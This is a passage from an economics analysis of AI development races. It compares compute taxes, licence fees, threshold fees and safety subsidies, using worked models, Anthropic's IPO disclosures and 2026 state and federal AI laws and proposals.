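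Later payments would lower the ratio again, because money due in the 2030s is worth less today. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026), Anthropic expects to spend part of the committed total by the end of 2030 and nearly all of the rest between 2031 and 2045. Earlier reports counted different contracts and treated conditional payments differently, so their totals range from $518 billion to $807 billion, but every version of the ratio is well below 1.6.

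Taken at face value, this puts the frontier in the range where the number of developers matters more than the price of compute. But in the model, a ratio of 0.54 with four developers also means a cumulative hazard of 1.6, or an 80% chance of catastrophe, which is hard to accept. Investors who paid $83 a share probably did not believe that, so something other than fear of catastrophe must be holding spending down.

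Compute may affect the odds of winning less than the model assumes. In the earlier variant of the benchmark contest, a developer had to quadruple its compute to double its odds. Four developers in that contest would have a ratio of 0.6 even with no danger, which is about what Anthropic's figures show. But the policy advice is the opposite, because doubling the price of compute would halve the total used, while removing two developers would cut it by only a third. We therefore can't tell from the spending figures whether fear is restraining the race or compute has diminishing returns.

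A compute shortage could make both charges ineffective for a while, since Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. Suppose m is 0.01 and the available chips allow a cumulative hazard of only 0.8. Four developers would want enough compute for a hazard of 2.2. A tax that doubled the price would lower that to 1.9, and a licence fee that left two developers would lower it to 0.95. Under either policy developers would still buy every chip, so the danger would not fall until supply caught up. In practice some of the compute would go to customers instead, so the result also depends on how much customers would pay for it.

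Money does not seem to be the limit in the near term. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and that $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due within 12 months. Compute costs also fell to 55% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

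There is some evidence that fear of an accident restrains developers as well. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei promised, on the day the company's shares began trading, to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and take as long as necessary to be confident that they are safe. The promise is weak evidence because he made it on the day of a share sale, but a delay that costs money is stronger evidence.

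In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that it tells investors it will lose to rivals unless it gets AI to improve AI. The developers in the model behave similarly, since each assumes that its rivals will keep going.

### How large developers think the prize is

Market value measures what investors expect, and the people who run a developer may expect more. Anthropic told investors that the work of the world's knowledge workers was worth more than $40 trillion last year, according to Hindustan Times' *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*. SpaceX, which also develops AI, had earlier estimated its own market at $28.5 trillion. The article notes that such a figure is not a sales forecast. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size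 estimate is outlandish* that analysts described an earlier Anthropic estimate of $30 trillion as marketing as much as mathematics.

If a developer could keep 1% of this $40 trillion as profit, it would earn $400 billion a year, and three years of that would exceed Anthropic's value at the offer price. A developer that believes such profits are possible has a strong reason to buy compute at almost any price.

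Unlike in the benchmark contest, the size of the prize affects how well a compute tax works here, because V is part of m. Suppose developers race at m = 1 and then come to believe that the prize is ten times as large, so that m falls to 0.1. The risk with four developers rises from 34% to 71%. Doubling the price of compute now lowers the risk only to 62%, while removing two developers lowers it to 51%. Removing developers is now the more effective policy, the reverse of the ranking at m = 1, although neither compute nor its danger has changed.

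Uncertainty about the prize therefore makes both a compute tax and a licence fee hard to set. A tax fixed as a share of the price of compute looks particularly weak here, since that price does not reflect what developers hope to win.

The evidence leans towards the lower half of the table, where the number of developers matters more. Developers spend little relative to what they stand to gain, they have plenty of cash, and the largest expect the prize to grow. This conclusion is far from certain, because diminishing returns to compute would produce much the same figures. Developers' responses to a change in price would be better evidence. If a sharp rise in rental prices made them cut training runs, the cost of compute would be a real restraint. If they cut something else or paid the higher prices, a tax would probably do little to slow them.

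### What the model leaves out

In this model, compute only makes development faster and more dangerous. Real developers use some of their compute for safety research, so a tax can reduce safety as well as speed, as it does in Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager. The model also leaves out the extra time that a slower race gives to safety research. Including it would make any policy that delays the race look better than it does in the tables.

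In this comparison, a developer loses only the prize in a catastrophe. If each developer also lost something worth as much as the whole prize, such as an existing business or the lives of the people who run it, they would be much more careful. With free compute, the risk would be 45% instead of 95% with four developers, and 28% instead of 63% with two. Each developer counts this extra loss in full, however many rivals it has, but counts only its own share of a lost prize. However, a developer may expect to suffer the extra loss even if it stays out of the race, which weakens the effect of a fee, as explained in the earlier discussion of bystanders.

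In the model, developers can also change their minds freely, which long contracts prevent. CNA's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors many parts of its agreements cannot be cancelled or require payment whether or not it uses the compute. IBTimes UK cites a Reuters report that this applied to about 80% of an earlier total of $518 billion.

Such contracts would weaken a fee as well as a tax. In the example with fixed costs of 1.3% of the prize, the fourth developer's compute bill is about 0.55% of the prize. If it still owes that money after leaving and cannot resell the compute, a fee has to exceed 1.5% of the prize to drive it out, instead of 0.9%, so the 1% fee that removed it earlier would remove nobody.

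Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing power to Anthropic, resell its Claude models and compete with it, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026). If a licence fee drove Google out of the race, Google could still rent its data centres to the remaining developers. A tax on rented compute would cost Google less than it would cost Anthropic if Google could use its own chips untaxed.

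Shared ownership may make the race a little less intense. The Tech Portal reports that Amazon and Google each held a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, which is at least 9% of the company. For each dollar of expected prize that Google takes from Anthropic, it loses about 9 cents on its Anthropic shares. The model assumes that a company gains the full amount it takes from a rival, so it overstates how hard these companies would race against each other.

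All developers in the model are also alike, see one another's choices and pay the same taxes. But a fifth developer drawn in by a less intense race is especially likely to come from a country without a tax, because it would gain from the others' restraint without paying the tax itself.

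## Combining a charge on entry with a charge or subsidy on compute

A compute tax can slow every developer but attract a new one, and a licence fee can remove a developer but lead its rivals to buy more compute. Using both might solve both problems. In the 1980s, environmental economists argued about whether a government that taxes pollution also needs to charge firms for entering the industry, and much of their reasoning applies to AI.

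### Why a tax alone can fail

Carlton and Loury (1980), in *The Limitations of Pigouvian Taxes as a Long-Run Remedy for Externalities*, study an industry of many small, identical firms that each produce most cheaply at one particular scale. The industry's harm to outsiders, D(n, q), depends on the number of firms, n, and the output of each, q.

A corrective tax on output gives the best result for society if no firm can enter or leave, but generally not if firms can. A tax of $1 a unit raises a firm's average cost by $1 at every scale, so the scale with the lowest average cost stays the same. Some firms leave, the price rises until it covers the tax, and each remaining firm produces as much as it did before.

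In the benchmark contest, a compute tax does the opposite, because it reduces each developer's compute without changing the number of developers. Either way, a government that cares about both the number of developers and the compute each one uses has only one charge with which to control them.

Carlton and Loury show that adding a lump sum for each firm always solves the problem. The lump sum equals the harm that one more firm adds, less the tax that this firm already pays:

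F* = ∂D/∂n − t·q.

The lump sum is a fee when part of the harm doesn't depend on scale, such as the pollution a steel furnace emits each time it starts up. Suppose a developer adds $2 billion of expected harm by entering the race and another $0.5 billion for each unit of compute it buys. A tax of $0.5 billion a unit covers only the harm from compute, so the government should add a licence fee of $2 billion.

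When harm grows faster than scale, the lump sum paired with a compute tax should be a subsidy. Suppose 10 units of compute do $1 billion of harm and 20 units do $4 billion. A developer with 10 units adds about $0.2 billion of harm with its last unit, so a tax at that rate collects $2 billion, twice the harm the developer does. The government can correct this by exempting half of the developer's compute from the tax, which amounts to a $1 billion subsidy. If larger training runs are disproportionately dangerous, the best policy therefore favours more and smaller developers, the opposite of a licence fee's effect.

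These results assume a market where firms take prices as given and the number of firms varies smoothly. A race between a handful of developers for one prize is very different, so the formula is a better guide to whether the government needs a fee or a subsidy than to how large it should be.

### A tax on the harm itself

Spulber (1985), in *Effluent Regulation and Long-Run Optimality*, argues that Carlton and Loury need a lump sum only because they tax output instead of pollution. A tax on emissions gives firms a reason to clean up their production, which a tax on output does not. In Spulber's model, a corrective tax on emissions gives the right number of firms, the right scale and the right effort to clean up, without a lump sum. He rejects the idea that harm could depend separately on the number of firms, because "only total effluents can cause damage".

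The two papers are compatible. If a furnace emits smoke each time it starts up, a tax on smoke covers the start-ups, but a tax on steel doesn't. Similarly, a government that could measure the hazard each developer adds could tax it and would have much less need for a licence fee. Nobody can measure that hazard, so a real tax has to fall on compute, one of the inputs a developer uses to create it. Spulber warns that charges and rules aimed at particular inputs work less well than a charge on the pollution itself. A compute tax, for example, gives a developer no reason to test its models more or guard them better.

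Even a perfect tax on hazard might need a small fee when there are few developers. Spulber assumes that each firm is too small to affect the harm done by the next unit of pollution, but accepts that large firms are an exception. When each extra unit does more harm than the one before, a large firm's tax bill exceeds the harm it adds, and the government should give some of the money back.

A catastrophe works the other way, because it can happen only once. Suppose it would cost outsiders $100 billion and each of four developers adds 0.3 to cumulative hazard. The fourth developer raises the probability of a catastrophe from about 59% to 70%, which costs outsiders $10.5 billion. A tax based on the harm from the last bit of hazard collects only $9 billion from that developer, so the government should add an entry fee of $1.5 billion.

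Spulber also finds that a limit on each firm's emissions brings in too many firms, because each firm can pollute free of charge up to the limit, which leaves more profit for newcomers. A compute cap has the same effect in the benchmark contest. If each developer could buy no more than 10 units, the four developers would use 40 units instead of 75, and each would make a profit of $10 billion. Two more developers would then enter, raising total compute to 60 units. A licence fee of just over $5 billion would keep them out.

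### Total compute or separate frontiers

Whether a compute tax needs a licence fee alongside it depends on where the danger comes from. Some of it probably grows with total compute, because more compute means larger training runs and more of them. Some of it comes with each developer that builds its own frontier systems, because each has models that someone could steal and a security team that could make a mistake. Each also has to learn how to make its systems safe, unless its rivals share what they know.

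Gan divides the hazard into two kinds. State hazard builds up every month that a developer has a dangerous model in use. Step hazard comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Gan assumes that each makes up half of the danger at full speed. If each developer carries its own hazard, a fee that removes a developer also removes both kinds of hazard that it carries. The monthly build-up of state hazard is also a reason to charge an annual fee rather than a one-off fee.

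The table shows how much the source of the danger matters in the benchmark contest, where no developer holds back for fear of a catastrophe. The hazards are hypothetical, and every row starts with four developers and a cumulative hazard of 0.75. The tax of $1 billion per unit of compute doubles its price, and the fee of $10 billion reduces the number of developers from four to two.

| Source of the danger | No charge | Tax | Fee | Tax and fee |
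|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 53% | 31% | 39% | 22% |
| Half compute, half presence | 53% | 43% | 35% | 27% |
| Presence only | 53% | 53% | 31% | 31% |

With these two charges, the fee lowers risk more than the tax does when a developer's mere presence accounts for more than a quarter of the danger. A larger tax would change this threshold. If presence is the only source of danger, no tax on compute lowers risk, however high it is. Using both charges gives the lowest risk, or ties for it, whatever the source of the danger. This should therefore appeal to a government that doesn't know the source, provided it can accept having only two developers.

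### Entrants that take business from each other

A licence fee can also be justified for reasons unrelated to danger. *Free entry and social inefficiency* (Mankiw and Whinston, 1986) shows that when a new firm causes existing firms to produce less, entry is worth more to the new firm than to society. The new firm gains the business it takes from others, but for society much of that business has only moved between firms. Markets for similar products therefore tend to attract too many firms.

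A race for a single prize is an extreme case, because everything an entrant expects to win comes from its rivals. In the benchmark contest without charges, the fourth developer makes a profit of $1.25 billion, and its entry costs the other three a total of about $14.6 billion. Together, the four developers are $13.3 billion worse off, because they spend another $5 billion on fixed costs and $8.3 billion more on compute to compete for the same prize.

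*Free entry versus socially optimal entry*, a 2014 article that generalises Mankiw and Whinston's result, finds that too few firms enter, rather than too many, when each new firm brings business to the others. An AI developer that published its safety methods would help its rivals in a similar way, so a fee that kept it out could do harm.

Customers may also benefit from entry. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* estimates the cost of excess entry using data on 135 metropolitan areas in the United States. It notes that lower prices or greater variety can offset the business that a newcomer takes from existing firms. People who use AI models benefit from both, so an entry fee harms them in a way that the benchmark contest leaves out.

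Business taking also affects the best level of a pollution tax. In markets with a few large firms, economists usually expect the best tax to be lower than the harm from pollution, because these firms already hold back output to keep prices high. Katsoulacos and Xepapadeas, in *Environmental Policy Under Oligopoly with Endogenous Market Structure*, find that the best tax can instead be higher than the harm when the number of firms responds to it. A likely reason is that a high tax also pushes out firms whose entry wasted money. They also find that a licence fee combined with a tax below the harm can do better than the high tax alone.

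In the benchmark contest, even a very high compute tax would not drive anyone out, so it could not even partly replace a licence fee. The case for using both charges is therefore stronger there than in an ordinary polluting industry.

Established companies may like the result too. Schoonbeek and de Vries (2008) look for conditions in which a government and an established firm would both prefer the weaker competition that an environmental tax can create. If AI charges had the same effect, a developer's support for them would be weak evidence that they made anyone safer.

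### Scarce resources and the critical number of firms

Firms in these models can buy as many resources as they find profitable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues instead model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending more on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending more on safety lowers the risk of what they call doom but delays AGI.

When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they devote a larger share of it to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom when it does. Mergers should therefore lower the risk even if the industry kept all its chips.

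Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when there are fewer of them than the model's critical number, and race at an expected loss when there are more. The two players in Tan's model can also race at a loss, but they have already developed their systems and are deciding when to deploy them. Having few developers may therefore prevent a race at a loss during development without preventing one at deployment.

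Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in expectation. It raises the risk of doom when there are more firms than the critical number, but can lower the risk when there are fewer.

This fits Dziuda's advice to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. The order matters because supporting a crowded race would make it more dangerous. Even with few firms, support would bring AGI sooner, so a government that wanted more time to write laws or prepare its defences might still prefer a tax.

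It is hard to tell which side of the critical number the industry is on, because share prices reflect only the money investors could lose. Investors in Anthropic's share sale presumably expected its race to pay off, which would put the industry below the critical number and favour support. But developers that also counted the lives at stake could expect a loss from achieving AGI even while their shares did well.

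Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also consider commitments to go slower. According to a summary by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, a convincing commitment by one firm should lead its competitors to slow down too. Gan finds that this depends on the number of developers, N. If one developer slows down slightly, its rivals follow only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that each developer keeps if it loses. This always holds with two developers, but with three the prize has to be worth more than three times that business, and with four, more than eight times. A fee that reduced the number of developers could therefore make voluntary restraint more effective.

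A cautious public project can also help in their model by offering a safer route to AGI and encouraging private firms to take more care. The Harris School of Public Policy says that Switzerland is advancing a similar approach. A licence fee should probably exempt such a project, since its entry lowers the risk.

### When the fee comes out of the compute budget

In the benchmark contest, a developer can raise whatever money it needs, so paying a fee doesn't change how much compute it can afford, but it does if the developer's budget is fixed. Suppose a developer has $30 billion for the fee and compute together, a unit of compute costs $1 billion, and the developer would like to buy more than 30 units. A fee of $5 billion leaves it with enough for 25 units. A tax of $0.2 billion a unit would also leave it with enough for 25 units, so either charge cuts the compute it puts into the race from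 30 units to 25.

A fixed budget can also stop the fee from affecting entry. Suppose four identical developers compete for the $100 billion prize, and each has $12 billion to spend after fixed costs, which is less than the $18.75 billion it would otherwise spend on compute. A $4 billion fee cuts each developer's compute from 12 units to 8, and the total from 48 to 32. Each developer still has a 25% chance of winning and still spends $12 billion, so its profit stays at $8 billion and none of them leaves.

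The fee still drives out developers with much smaller budgets than their rivals. Suppose two developers have $20 billion each, a third has $5 billion, and compute costs $1 billion a unit. After a $4 billion fee, they can buy 16, 16 and 1 units, which cuts the small developer's chance of winning from 11% to 3%. It would lose money by staying, so it drops out, and the other two can't afford to replace its compute. Total compute falls from 45 units to 32. A tax of $0.25 billion a unit would cut every developer's compute by a fifth, to a total of 36 units, without changing anyone's chance of winning.

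The effect on safety is less predictable. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' result on resources suggests that a fee that takes money from every developer without driving any out would raise the risk of doom in a race with few firms and lower it in a crowded one. This is an inference from their general finding about resources, since their abstract doesn't mention a licence fee.

A fee takes away only money, which may not be what developers are short of. If they lack chips or skilled researchers, the fee mainly matters when it drives a developer out and its chips and staff go to the others. This is close to the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which fewer firms share a fixed pool. The largest developers seem to be short of chips or researchers rather than money. Anthropic, for example, has plenty of cash but still has to book compute far in advance. Newcomers are more likely to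 be short of money, so a fee also reduces the compute they can buy.

### Matching the charges to the race

A compute tax on its own makes most sense when danger grows with total compute and few outsiders are close to joining the race. The case for it is stronger if powerful systems are much harder to make safe than weaker ones. The tax also avoids the concentration of power that a licence fee causes. However, developers who can move their training abroad can avoid both the tax and a domestic licence fee.

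The case for adding a fee is stronger when a slower race would attract newcomers. In the earlier worked comparison, a tax of 36 times the price of compute brought in three more developers and left the risk at 57%. Adding a licence fee of about 2% of the prize would have kept the number at four and lowered the risk to 52%. The fee has to rise with the tax, because a safer race is more attractive to join. When the tax only doubled the price, a fee of 0.2% of the prize would have been enough to keep the fifth developer out.

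A fee and a tax also suit a race with more than the critical number of developers, where having fewer developers and giving each fewer resources both lower the risk. If the fee then brought the number of developers below the critical number, the government might have to replace the tax with a subsidy.

An entry fee combined with a compute subsidy suits a race with few developers that would spend more on safety if they had more resources. Subsidizing all compute would also fund faster development, so a subsidy for safety research alone would work better, although the government would then have to distinguish that research from other work.

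Gan's results give a rough idea of how much such a subsidy could achieve. When he raises the share of compute that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe with three racing developers falls from 75% to 54%, about as much as it would if one of them were removed. The drop is limited partly because the developers race faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute. If they kept to a common pace, the same safety share would bring the risk down to 4%.

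Making safety research more productive has a similar drawback. In Gan's model, a 25% improvement would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if developers kept their speed, but they speed up, so it falls only to 66%. A subsidy therefore does more good when combined with a measure that limits speed. A licence fee limits speed only by reducing the number of developers.

The subsidy must also avoid cancelling the fee. If the government in the benchmark contest charges each developer $10 billion and gives each one a $10 billion grant, taking part costs the same as before and all four developers still enter. A $10 billion credit that pays only for safety compute works better because it is worth less to a developer than cash. If $3 billion of each developer's $5 billion fixed costs already goes on safety compute, the credit saves the developer that $3 billion and pays for $7 billion of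 additional safety work. Taking part then costs $12 billion, slightly more than the $11.1 billion each developer would earn if three entered, so only two enter. The fees they pay cover the cost of the credits.

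## Fees that start at a compute threshold, and the charges on the table in 2026

So far the licence fee has been the same for every developer in the race. Real AI rules usually exempt smaller developers by applying only above some level of compute, revenue or spending. When a fee starts at a compute threshold, a developer can pay it, leave the race, or stay in and keep its compute just below the threshold. The fee can therefore change how much compute a developer uses even when the number of rivals stays the same.

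### Stopping at the threshold

In the benchmark contest, four developers compete for a $100 billion prize and each buy 18.75 units of compute at $1 billion a unit. Suppose the government charges a fee only to developers that use more than 15 units.

A developer that cuts back to 15 units while its rivals stay at 18.75 saves $3.75 billion on compute. Its chance of winning falls from 25% to about 21%, which costs it $3.95 billion. Stopping at the threshold therefore costs it only about $0.2 billion, and it will stop there once the fee is higher than that. The cost is so low because the last units a developer buys add barely more to its winnings than their price. If x* is the compute it would buy without the fee, T is the threshold, X is total compute and c is the price of a unit, the cost of stopping is roughly

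c(x* − T)²/X.

The fee needed to enforce a threshold T is proportional to the square of the gap between T and the developer's planned compute x*, so halving the gap cuts the fee to a quarter.

Holding all four developers at 15 units takes a larger fee. Total compute is then 60 units instead of 75, so each further unit raises a developer's chance of winning by more. A developer that exceeded the threshold would buy 22.1 units, win 33% of the time and gain about $0.84 billion before paying the fee, so all four stopping at the threshold is an equilibrium once the fee reaches that amount. At lower fees, some may stop and others pay. At $0.5 billion, for example, three developers stop at 15 units and the fourth pays the fee and buys 22.1.

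If the government charged every developer $0.84 billion regardless of compute, the fee would only raise money, like the $1 billion licence fee earlier. The threshold fee cuts total compute by a fifth, and it raises no money if every developer stops before the fee applies.

The threshold also raises developers' profits. Each still has a 25% chance of winning but spends $3.75 billion less on compute, so its profit rises from $1.25 billion to $5 billion. Higher profits attract new developers. If a fifth joined and all five stopped at 15 units, total compute would return to 75 units. Each would win $20 billion on average and spend $15 billion on compute and $5 billion on fixed costs, so the fifth developer would just break even. Without the threshold, it would lose $1 billion.

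The table shows other thresholds. Fees are in billions of dollars, and the last two columns assume the fee is large enough to hold everyone at the threshold.

| Threshold (units) | Fee that makes one developer stop | Fee that holds all four there | Total compute with four | Developers if newcomers can join | Total compute then |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 68 | 4 | 68 |
| 15 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 60 | 4 or 5 | 60 or 75 |
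| 12 | 0.67 | 3.0 | 48 | 5 | 60 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 5.5 | 40 | 6 | 60 |

Lowering the threshold from 15 units to 10 would cut compute by another third if the number of developers stayed at four. With free entry, compute would fall little or not at all, because newcomers would use what the existing developers give up.

A threshold fee is also easy to set too low. If the prize were worth $110 billion instead of $100 billion, the fee needed to hold four developers at 15 units would rise from $0.84 billion to $1.79 billion. If the price of compute fell by 30%, the fee needed would rise to $4.75 billion. A developer that is no longer deterred by the fee goes well past the threshold, because it pays the same fee whether it uses 16 units or 25.

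A tax on only the units above the threshold avoids this jump. A tax of $0.25 billion on each unit above 15 would keep each of the four developers at 15. If the prize turned out to be $110 billion, each would buy 16.5 units, so a mistake about the prize would make the policy less effective but not useless.

This works only if the threshold is reasonably close to the amount of compute developers want to use. If the threshold were below about 9.7 units, a developer that stopped there while its rivals carried on would win too little to cover its fixed costs. It would again have to pay the fee or leave the race, so the threshold fee would work like an ordinary licence fee.

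### Where the real thresholds fall

Under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, only large frontier developers have to register and pay. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), a frontier developer is one that trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

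The compute threshold applies to each model separately and counts any fine-tuning or other further training the developer does on it. A developer could therefore use a great deal of compute on several models that each stay below the threshold. Whether this would help it in the race depends on how much one very large model is worth compared with several smaller ones. The threshold is also a fixed number of operations, so more developers cross it each year as compute gets cheaper and budgets grow.

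The revenue test gives a developer no direct reason to train less. A well-funded company could spend billions on training before it sold anything and owe nothing. It might delay sales to stay below $500 million, but a small charge is unlikely to justify that.

The RAISE Act 2.0, which New York legislators Andrew Gounardes and Jordan Wright introduced at the end of October 2026, would close this gap. It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion over three years developing frontier models, whether or not they have released a product, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). This threshold is closer to the one in the worked example because it depends on what a developer puts into the race.

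The threshold of $1 billion over three years is still far below what the leaders spend. Anthropic's compute bill for training, research and internal use was at least $5.9 billion in the first half of 2026, or almost $1 billion a month, according to the Tom's Hardware estimate used earlier. Anthropic would have to give up nearly all of its research to stay under the threshold. Any fee attached to it would therefore be an ordinary licence fee for the leaders, and could make only much smaller companies hold back their spending.

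The July 2026 text of the U.S. House of Representatives bill *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines AI-related development expenditures to include spending on security and evaluation as well as on training. If a fee started at some level of this spending, a developer just above that level could avoid the fee by testing its models less. Excluding safety spending would remove that incentive, but developers would then have a reason to label other work as safety.

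### What New York will charge

New York's RAISE Act contains the closest thing to a licence fee now in law. Section 1428, published as New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and "paying the required share". They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the information changes materially.

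The share is a portion of what it costs the state to run the law. New York's Department of Financial Services, which also oversees banks and insurers, divides those costs among the large developers "in pro rata shares". The section sets neither an amount nor a formula. The charge is a licence fee in the sense used here if the department divides the costs equally, but closer to a very small tax on sales if it divides them by revenue.

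When developers split a fixed bill, each one that leaves raises the cost for the others. In the benchmark contest, the fourth developer leaves once its share exceeds $1.25 billion, so a total bill of more than $5 billion would push it out. The remaining three would then pay at least $1.67 billion each, which they could afford because each would earn $11.1 billion in gross profit.

The actual bill will be far lower. The department funds all its work through assessments, according to a document published by the New York State Assembly, so its other assessments give a rough idea of scale. A budget table from PEF, a union of New York State employees, lists the department's assessment for overseeing virtual currency businesses at about $15.5 million a year.

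If the AI office cost the same and five large developers split the bill equally, each would pay about $3.1 million a year. Anthropic spends that much on compute for training, research and internal use in a little over two hours. The AI office could cost much more, because it needs people who understand frontier models. But even if it cost $100 million a year and one developer paid for all of it, the bill would equal only about three days of Anthropic's spending on that compute.

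The penalties are small too. A developer that fails to file owes $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year, plus the assessments it should have paid. For other violations, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The same report describes a new state centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems. New York is therefore funding at least part of its technical capacity without charging developers.

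### Audits and the White House Accord

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, Senate Bill 315, became law in early July 2026. It goes further than the laws in California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also lists a duty to file disclosure statements and pay fees, but gives no amount.

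An audit is mostly a fixed cost of taking part. A developer pays for it whether its next model is large or very large, although an auditor will probably charge more to examine a company with more models and staff. Unlike a fee, an audit adds some safety directly if the auditor finds problems and the developer fixes them.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It also relies on an external auditor, along with internal controls and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). None of these is a payment to the government or depends on how much compute a company uses. The companies' costs are for the auditor and the staff who run the controls.

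The accord is also voluntary and has no legal force. A developer that found its terms expensive could refuse to sign, or sign and do less than it promised, and still stay in the race. The accord could improve safety if companies keep to it, but it cannot influence entry as a compulsory charge would. It could even slightly increase the advantage of a rival outside the accord, which avoids the cost of the controls and any delay they cause.

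### Whether these costs could change who races

None of these costs looks large enough to make a leading developer leave. If a developer's share of New York's costs is $3.1 million a year and the race lasts five years, it would pay $15.5 million in total, about an eightieth of the fee at which the fourth developer drops out of the benchmark contest. If an annual audit cost another $10 million, the total would be about $65 million, or a twentieth of that fee. The prize in the benchmark is $100 billion, and the charges would matter less if it were larger.

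A small fee can still change a developer's behaviour if the threshold is a little below the compute it plans to use. In the benchmark contest, a fee of $15.5 million, less than a thousandth of the developer's compute bill, is enough to make it cut about 1.1 units, or 6%, from its planned compute to avoid crossing the threshold. But this works only for a developer close to the threshold, and the leaders are far above all the thresholds now in law or proposed.

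The charges could matter more to smaller developers, because the cost of compliance does not fall in proportion to revenue. If registration, audits, safety frameworks and incident reporting cost $15 million a year, they would take 3% of the revenue of a developer that had just passed $500 million, and about 0.05% of Anthropic's revenue at its pace in the first half of 2026. A 3% cost could persuade a company with thin margins to train smaller models or build on somebody else's. It probably would not stop a company that had already raised the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to train a frontier model.

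Complying with three states' rules also costs less than three times as much as complying with one state's, because a developer can reuse most of its safety framework. According to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026), the laws in New York, California and Illinois together have created a de facto national standard for reporting on safety and serious incidents. Where the rules differ, a developer can follow the stricter one, such as New York's 72-hour limit for reporting incidents instead of California's 15 days.

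### Most proposed taxes fall on use

Many more taxes than licence fees have been proposed, but few of the taxes are aimed at training. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes charges on data centres, chips, company revenue, and employers that replace workers. None of the 34 taxes training compute directly. The nearest are taxes on cloud computing, computer equipment, chip imports and exports, and the electricity that data centres use, and each of these would raise the cost of serving customers as well as training.

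Ramzanali wants these taxes to raise revenue, make data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and limit the power of large companies. He also argues that the tax system now favours AI. The five large technology companies that supply most of AI's infrastructure and distribution received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and many states exempt data centre equipment from sales tax.

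An exemption like this works as a compute subsidy. If a state with a 7% sales tax ended its exemption for servers, the price of compute there would rise by 7%. If every developer bought its servers in that state, total compute in the benchmark contest would fall by 6.5%. Ending an exemption may also be easier than creating a new tax, since the state already has the definitions and collectors it needs. However, developers could build in a state that kept its exemption.

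A token tax is a charge on the use of finished models. AI companies usually bill customers by the token, a small piece of text that is often part of a word. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage surcharge on tokens at the point of sale, so a 10% tax on a $1 bill would be 10 cents. They would charge only final consumers and exempt sales to other businesses, to avoid distorting AI development. They rate the risk to innovation as high for a tax on computing operations and low for a token tax.

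A token tax is a poor way to slow a race. It could reduce the prize, if developers expect to pay part of the tax out of their future profits. But it also reduces what they earn today by using compute to serve customers, which lowers the cost of moving that compute to training. In the benchmark contest, compute per developer depends on the prize divided by the cost of compute, so if a token tax cut both by 10%, developers would use the same amount of compute for training.

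*Future tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) gives a reason for not taxing training. It distinguishes final AI services, such as a chatbot subscription, from productive capital, the equipment and models companies use to produce other things. A tax on capital discourages investment that would make everyone richer later. That is a good reason to spare training if the aim is to replace lost income tax revenue with the least harm to growth, but if each extra unit of compute adds to the danger, the tax is meant to reduce investment in training.

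The table sorts the main proposals by their effect in the benchmark contest.

| Charge | What the developer or data centre pays for | Main aim | Likely effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tax | Sales to final users | Revenue as jobs disappear | Smaller prize, but cheaper compute for training |
| Tax on uses of AI that cut jobs | Certain uses, especially those leading to layoffs | Jobs and support for workers | Slightly smaller prize |
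| One-time tax paid in stock | Ownership of large AI companies | A public wealth fund | Almost none |
| Data centre electricity tax | Power, for training or customers | Revenue and local costs | Slightly dearer compute |
| Chip tariff or export fee | New chips | Trade policy or revenue | Dearer new compute |
| Compute tax | Operations, for training or for all uses | Revenue, or slowing AI | Dearer compute |

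The AI Tax and Work Protection Act would tax uses of AI. Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* describes it as narrower than Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time tax. Faivre and Cen describe Sanders's bill as a stock-based tax on large AI companies that would start a publicly owned fund.

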